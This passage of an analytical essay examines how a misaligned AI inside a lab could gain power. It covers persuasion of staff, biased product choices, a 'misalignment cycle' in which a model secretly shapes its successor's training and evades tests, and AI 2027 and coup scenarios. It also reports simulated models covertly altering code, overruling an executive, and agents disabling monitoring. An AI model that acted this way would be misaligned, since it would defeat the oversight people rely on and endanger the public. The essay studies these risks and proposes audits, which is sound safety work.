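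More than half of the specialists rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Neither experience, education nor distrust of AI reliably protected them from the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). An assessor who asks a lab's staff who makes the decisions may therefore get sincere but wrong answers.

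The trial was small, and the researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Both options were always reasonable, so the specialists lost nothing by agreeing, and the 86 percent rate doesn't show how often experts would accept bad advice. But a lab's researchers make many choices of this kind, such as which experiment to run first or which safety test to trust. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents the results as a problem for human oversight of AI-assisted work in general.

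The specialists also had good reason to listen to the agent. IT之家 reports that 55 percent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6 percent of those done with it, and that the AI-assisted ones took a median of 65 minutes instead of 90. Staff who rejected the agent's advice on principle would do worse work more slowly, so a lab can't easily tell them to stop relying on it.

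Professionals don't always defer to AI. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which radiologists often overrode an AI's confident predictions, even though the tool performed better than two-thirds of them. On average, having the predictions did not improve their work. Neither group seems to have known when to trust the AI, but the radiologists probably deferred less partly because they still read the scans themselves, whereas Claude Code had done much of the analysis in dispute.

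Older experiments suggest that experts can be swayed as easily as novices and be less likely to admit it. The Transmitter recounts one in which researchers gave estate agents and students false listing prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did, but most of the agents denied being influenced, while the students admitted it.

### What the persuasion experiments imply for trained staff

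In the farming trial the AI did the work as well as arguing for it, but other experiments test argument alone. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, although they had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

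Coaching helped the debaters only slightly, but the AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when the researchers held it to human length and speed. Without those limits, it answered at once with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. Much of its advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation, about 37 compared with 12 under the limits. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people were very bad at telling them apart.

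The AI could also persuade people to give money. In a further experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, however, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

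| Experiment | What the AI did | Result | Nearest situation in a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Argued openly with strangers for about 14 minutes | 12.9 points at first, 1.9 after 5 to 10 months | A model argues for a course of action just before a vote |
| Herdağdelen and colleagues | Helped with the analysis and argued honestly for an option chosen by coin flip | Experts chose that option 86 percent of the time | An agent recommends how to run or interpret an experiment |

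The two sets of results are consistent if people tend to drift back to views they have long held but readily accept help with a question they haven't settled. Specialists in the farming trial who had already taken a side were still 53 points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed, but they had probably held those views for only a few minutes.

For trained staff, ordinary technical advice looks more dangerous than attempts to change their long-held opinions. Knowledge of the issue helps a little. In Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more. The fading of persuasion over time helps only when people can reverse their decisions. It would not help a committee that approves an irreversible release on the day it hears the AI's case and has doubts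 months later.

None of these experiments tested an AI company's staff, who talk to models every day and know that models can mislead. The AI also never asked for anything alarming. Staff asked to disable a safeguard might refuse, as the software maintainer refused AISI's agent, and participants in the AI-box games at least knew what they were guarding against. The paper on the farming trial suggests that agents should present the best case for both options, or ask what the user thinks before giving an opinion. A lab could also limit the length of a model's arguments before an important decision, which would remove some of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

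### Code and products that customers use

A lab's products are designed to carry its models' output past the network restrictions. According to Sacra, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who each paid it at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and about 40 million smaller ones. Many of these customers let Claude write and run code on their computers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 such sessions and found that people usually decided what to do while Claude decided how to do it. The farming trial shows that how a task is done can determine the result.

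AI products already steer some choices towards their makers. *The Quiet Bundling*, a study in the newsletter Free Systems, reports that when coding agents wrote programs that use an AI model and were free to choose the provider, Claude chose Anthropic more than 80 percent of the time and OpenAI's agent Codex chose OpenAI essentially every time. When told that the other company's service was better, Codex mostly switched and Claude mostly did not. Agents asked to design a system for evaluating AI work also tended to give their own model the most authoritative role.

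These results could arise without a plan, since models may know their own company's tools best. The extra sales go to the lab, so an AI would still have to turn that influence to its own use. The choice of judge matters more, because a customer who lets an agent design the checks may end up with a model grading its own work.

A misaligned AI that wrote most of a lab's code could try to put something harmful into a product, such as a flaw that it could use later. This would reach customers without any weights leaving the cluster. But outsiders can examine a product. If a hidden behaviour appeared once in a million sessions, and each of the 40 million smaller customers ran one session a day, it would appear about 40 times a day. Somebody would still have to recognise it, and a behaviour that waits for a rare signal might never appear before the AI needed it. Even so, something that affects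 users is harder to keep secret when more people use the product.

Another obstacle is that the copies serving customers don't automatically know what the copies in the research cluster are planning. The two groups would act together only if they shared aims from training, or if someone or something changed their instructions. An AI that wants reliable partners among the copies in the lab's products therefore has to influence how the lab trains those copies.

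### The misalignment cycle

Pistillo and colleagues describe how that influence might compound from one model to the next, in what they call a "misalignment cycle":

1. A lab gives research work to a model without realising that it is misaligned.
2. The model influences its successor's training, for example by altering the training data or the system that scores the successor's answers.
3. It also interferes with the tests, so staff don't discover that the successor is misaligned.
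4. The lab puts the successor to work on research, where it is more capable than the first model and has the same opportunities.

This is perhaps the most direct route to power for an AI inside a lab. It doesn't depend on customers or governments, and the lab pays for all the computing. Reed's doubts about isolated self-improvement only partly apply, because a working lab can train on what it learns from real use of its products.

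The first step needs no security breach, because agents already generate and filter training data, supply some of the reward signals used in training, and analyse test results. The evidence that models would misuse this access comes mostly from simulations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe cases in which models acting as agents covertly changed code or mislabelled transcripts to shape later outcomes. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found that in one simulation Claude chose to overrule a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive. Lynch told the Bureau that Claude's motives may have been ethical but that he was worried it felt able to override people. Pistillo and colleagues also cite some evidence from real work, an OpenAI disclosure that its agents had started other copies with monitoring switched off.

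Staff might miss a misaligned successor. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a misaligned model, nicknamed Hacker-Opus, and standard tests failed to distinguish it from models in normal use. This shows a gap in the tests. But people created the model and knew what was wrong with it, so the experiment doesn't show whether an AI could produce such a model on purpose.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's traits by accident, including misalignment, when both start from the same base model. But nobody has reported a model deliberately passing its own unintended aims to its successor, let alone a series of models doing so. Pistillo and colleagues label their diagram of the cycle "illustrative". Researchers could test this by giving a model with a known hidden aim some control over training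 a small successor, under close watch, and measuring how often the aim carries over and how often staff notice.

An AI's aims may carry over badly to the next model. An AI that wants a loyal successor has its own version of the alignment problem, which no lab has solved. It would also have to work in secret while the lab's staff trained the same model towards different aims. Suppose that in each generation an aim has an 80 percent chance of surviving and a 90 percent chance of going undetected. It then has a 72 percent chance of getting through one generation and only a 19 percent chance of getting through five. An AI that understood this might prefer to slow its successor's development, since a more capable model with different aims would be a rival.

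The odds could be better for the AI. If the lab builds the successor by training the old model further, the old aims may persist by default. A shared vague preference, such as avoiding shutdown, might also be enough for the two to cooperate. And the process may not take five cycles, because a single successor could be capable enough to complete it.

Misbehaviour can also come from how agents work together. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a team of agents can act in misaligned ways even if each member received alignment training (*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*). A lab that tests its models one at a time could miss this. But if the problem lies in how the team is organised, a successor model might not inherit it unless the lab trained it on the team's records.

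The speed of research affects how many chances people get to break the cycle. Anthropic once estimated that its staff's productivity gain from AI would have to be about ten times larger to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that a roughly fivefold speedup of the work would be enough. If the second estimate is closer, new generations of models could arrive twice as often well before agents do all the work, and staff would have half as long to examine each one.

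### The lab's standing with investors and governments

Large labs can obtain things that an escaped model could not ask for. Investors fund their data centres, and governments give them contracts and listen to their views on new laws. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal AI regulation in June 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed the United Nations Security Council that September. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments might offer labs access to energy and better security in exchange for information about their internal models.

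An AI could influence all this through the people who prepare it. Executives already use models for this sort of work. Stix and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, telling an interviewer in 2025, "I think with AI and work with my colleagues". If a model drafts the forecasts that investors read or the arguments that officials hear, it can emphasise some points over others, as Claude Code did in the farming trial.

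This influence would be hard to detect because the AI and the lab may share many goals. A company might ask for more electricity, fewer inspections or protection from sudden shutdown orders purely for business reasons. An official who received such a request couldn't tell whether an AI had shaped it, and perhaps the executives couldn't either. No public evidence shows that any model has used a lab's standing for its own ends. Lawyers, directors and often competitors' lobbyists also read these requests, and they have their own reasons to look for mistakes.

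Stix and colleagues also warn of a danger that doesn't require a misaligned AI. If a company's internal models improved very quickly, the company could use them to build up power without anyone outside noticing, and this could gradually or abruptly disrupt democratic institutions. The danger here comes from the people who control the AI, but it overlaps with the danger of misalignment when those people no longer understand what the AI is doing.

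### Two scenarios that run from a lab to state power

Two well-known works from 2025 describe the whole process. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, is a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents take over its research. Staff find evidence that one of the agents, Agent-4, is misaligned. A committee of executives and officials must then decide whether to keep using it, with a Chinese project close behind. The committee slows down in one of the story's two endings, and the table below follows the other.

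*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, analyses how a few people could use AI to seize a country. Its main argument is that people who seize power have always needed many others to obey them, especially soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI that does their jobs would remove this check. One danger the paper describes is a "secret loyalty", in which someone covertly builds AI systems to serve a particular person, and those systems pass the loyalty to their successors.

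| Scenario | Step | Does it depend on human cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | OpenBrain gives most of its research to Agent-4 | Yes. Managers assign the work |
| *AI 2027* | Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's aims | Partly. Staff keep it running and fail to stop it |
| *AI 2027* | The committee votes to continue despite the warning | Yes |
| *AI 2027* | Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the company and the government | Yes. Leaders act on its advice |
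| *AI 2027* | The government opens special zones for robot factories and uses AI in the military | Yes. It needs permits, money and workers |
| *AI 2027* | The American and Chinese AIs arrange a deal that serves themselves | Yes. Both governments accept it |
| *AI 2027* | The AIs kill humanity, using robots to run the economy afterwards | No |
| *AI-Enabled Coups* | A leader gains sole control of the best AI or gives it a secret loyalty | Yes, from a few insiders. Others fail to check |
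| *AI-Enabled Coups* | The government and the armed forces adopt the AI | Yes. Officials buy it and trust it |
| *AI-Enabled Coups* | AI replaces the people who could refuse an order | Yes, until it has replaced enough of them |
| *AI-Enabled Coups* | The leader seizes power | Very little |

Most of the steps in both scenarios need people's help, but few require those people to understand what they are helping with. The officials who approve the factories in *AI 2027* believe they are keeping ahead of China. This differs from the usual idea of recruiting human allies, because an AI that works through a lab needs ordinary employees to keep doing their jobs, and they may see no reason to stop.

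The need for cooperation also gives people several chances to refuse, but these become less useful over time. Refusing is least disruptive at the start, when a lab can take work away from a model and accept some delay. By the last step in either scenario, refusing no longer has any effect. *AI 2027* makes the committee's vote the turning point for this reason, though real companies might never face such a clear choice. The evidence of misalignment could be weaker, or arrive in pieces that nobody connects, as it did at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face.

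The scenarios are limited as evidence in the same way as the misalignment cycle. They show that a sequence of plausible steps can lead from a research cluster to control of a state, but not how likely that sequence is. *AI 2027* also gives its AI great skill in politics, one of the fields where sealed copies would have the least to practise on. An AI with access to a lab's customers and staff could practise more, but only on the people it hoped to deceive.

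### Rivals, slow institutions and outside auditors

Other labs are a partial check. They can study a competitor's products, sell alternatives to its customers and use different models to monitor their own agents. A government that takes advice from several companies' models is harder for any one company to capture. But competition also encourages handoff, since each company expects an early lead to grow. In *AI 2027*, fear of a rival persuades the committee to continue. Staff may resist the pressure. Pistillo and colleagues cite a statement on pacing AI development that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026.

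The institutional bottlenecks Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply fully to robot factories, military adoption and international deals, each of which would normally take years. They barely affect the misalignment cycle, which happens inside one company that is trying to move as fast as it can. An AI blocked for a long time in its dealings with the state could therefore use that time to improve its successors, provided it stayed undetected throughout.

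Outside auditors could examine the steps that institutions don't slow down. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Pistillo and colleagues doubt that voluntary arrangements like this one will be enough in the long run.

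How much these auditors can find depends on their access. METR's assessment at Anthropic is the most extensive independent one so far, but the published version left out most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check of how much computing went to safety work was dropped midway. Auditors may also depend on summaries that the lab's agents wrote. They will usually arrive after the event, while agents act within minutes. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewers working at Anthropic's usual rate of 50 a week would need almost two years to read them, though a company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

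Pistillo and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on the lab's own account. Auditors could plant flawed code among the agents' work, or put flawed proposals before the executives who approve large decisions, and count how often the flaws get through. Airport security managers test screeners the same way, by inserting pictures of weapons into their X-ray images. Apollo Research has already done this to automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody has published such a test of the human reviewers who are supposed to catch what the monitors miss.
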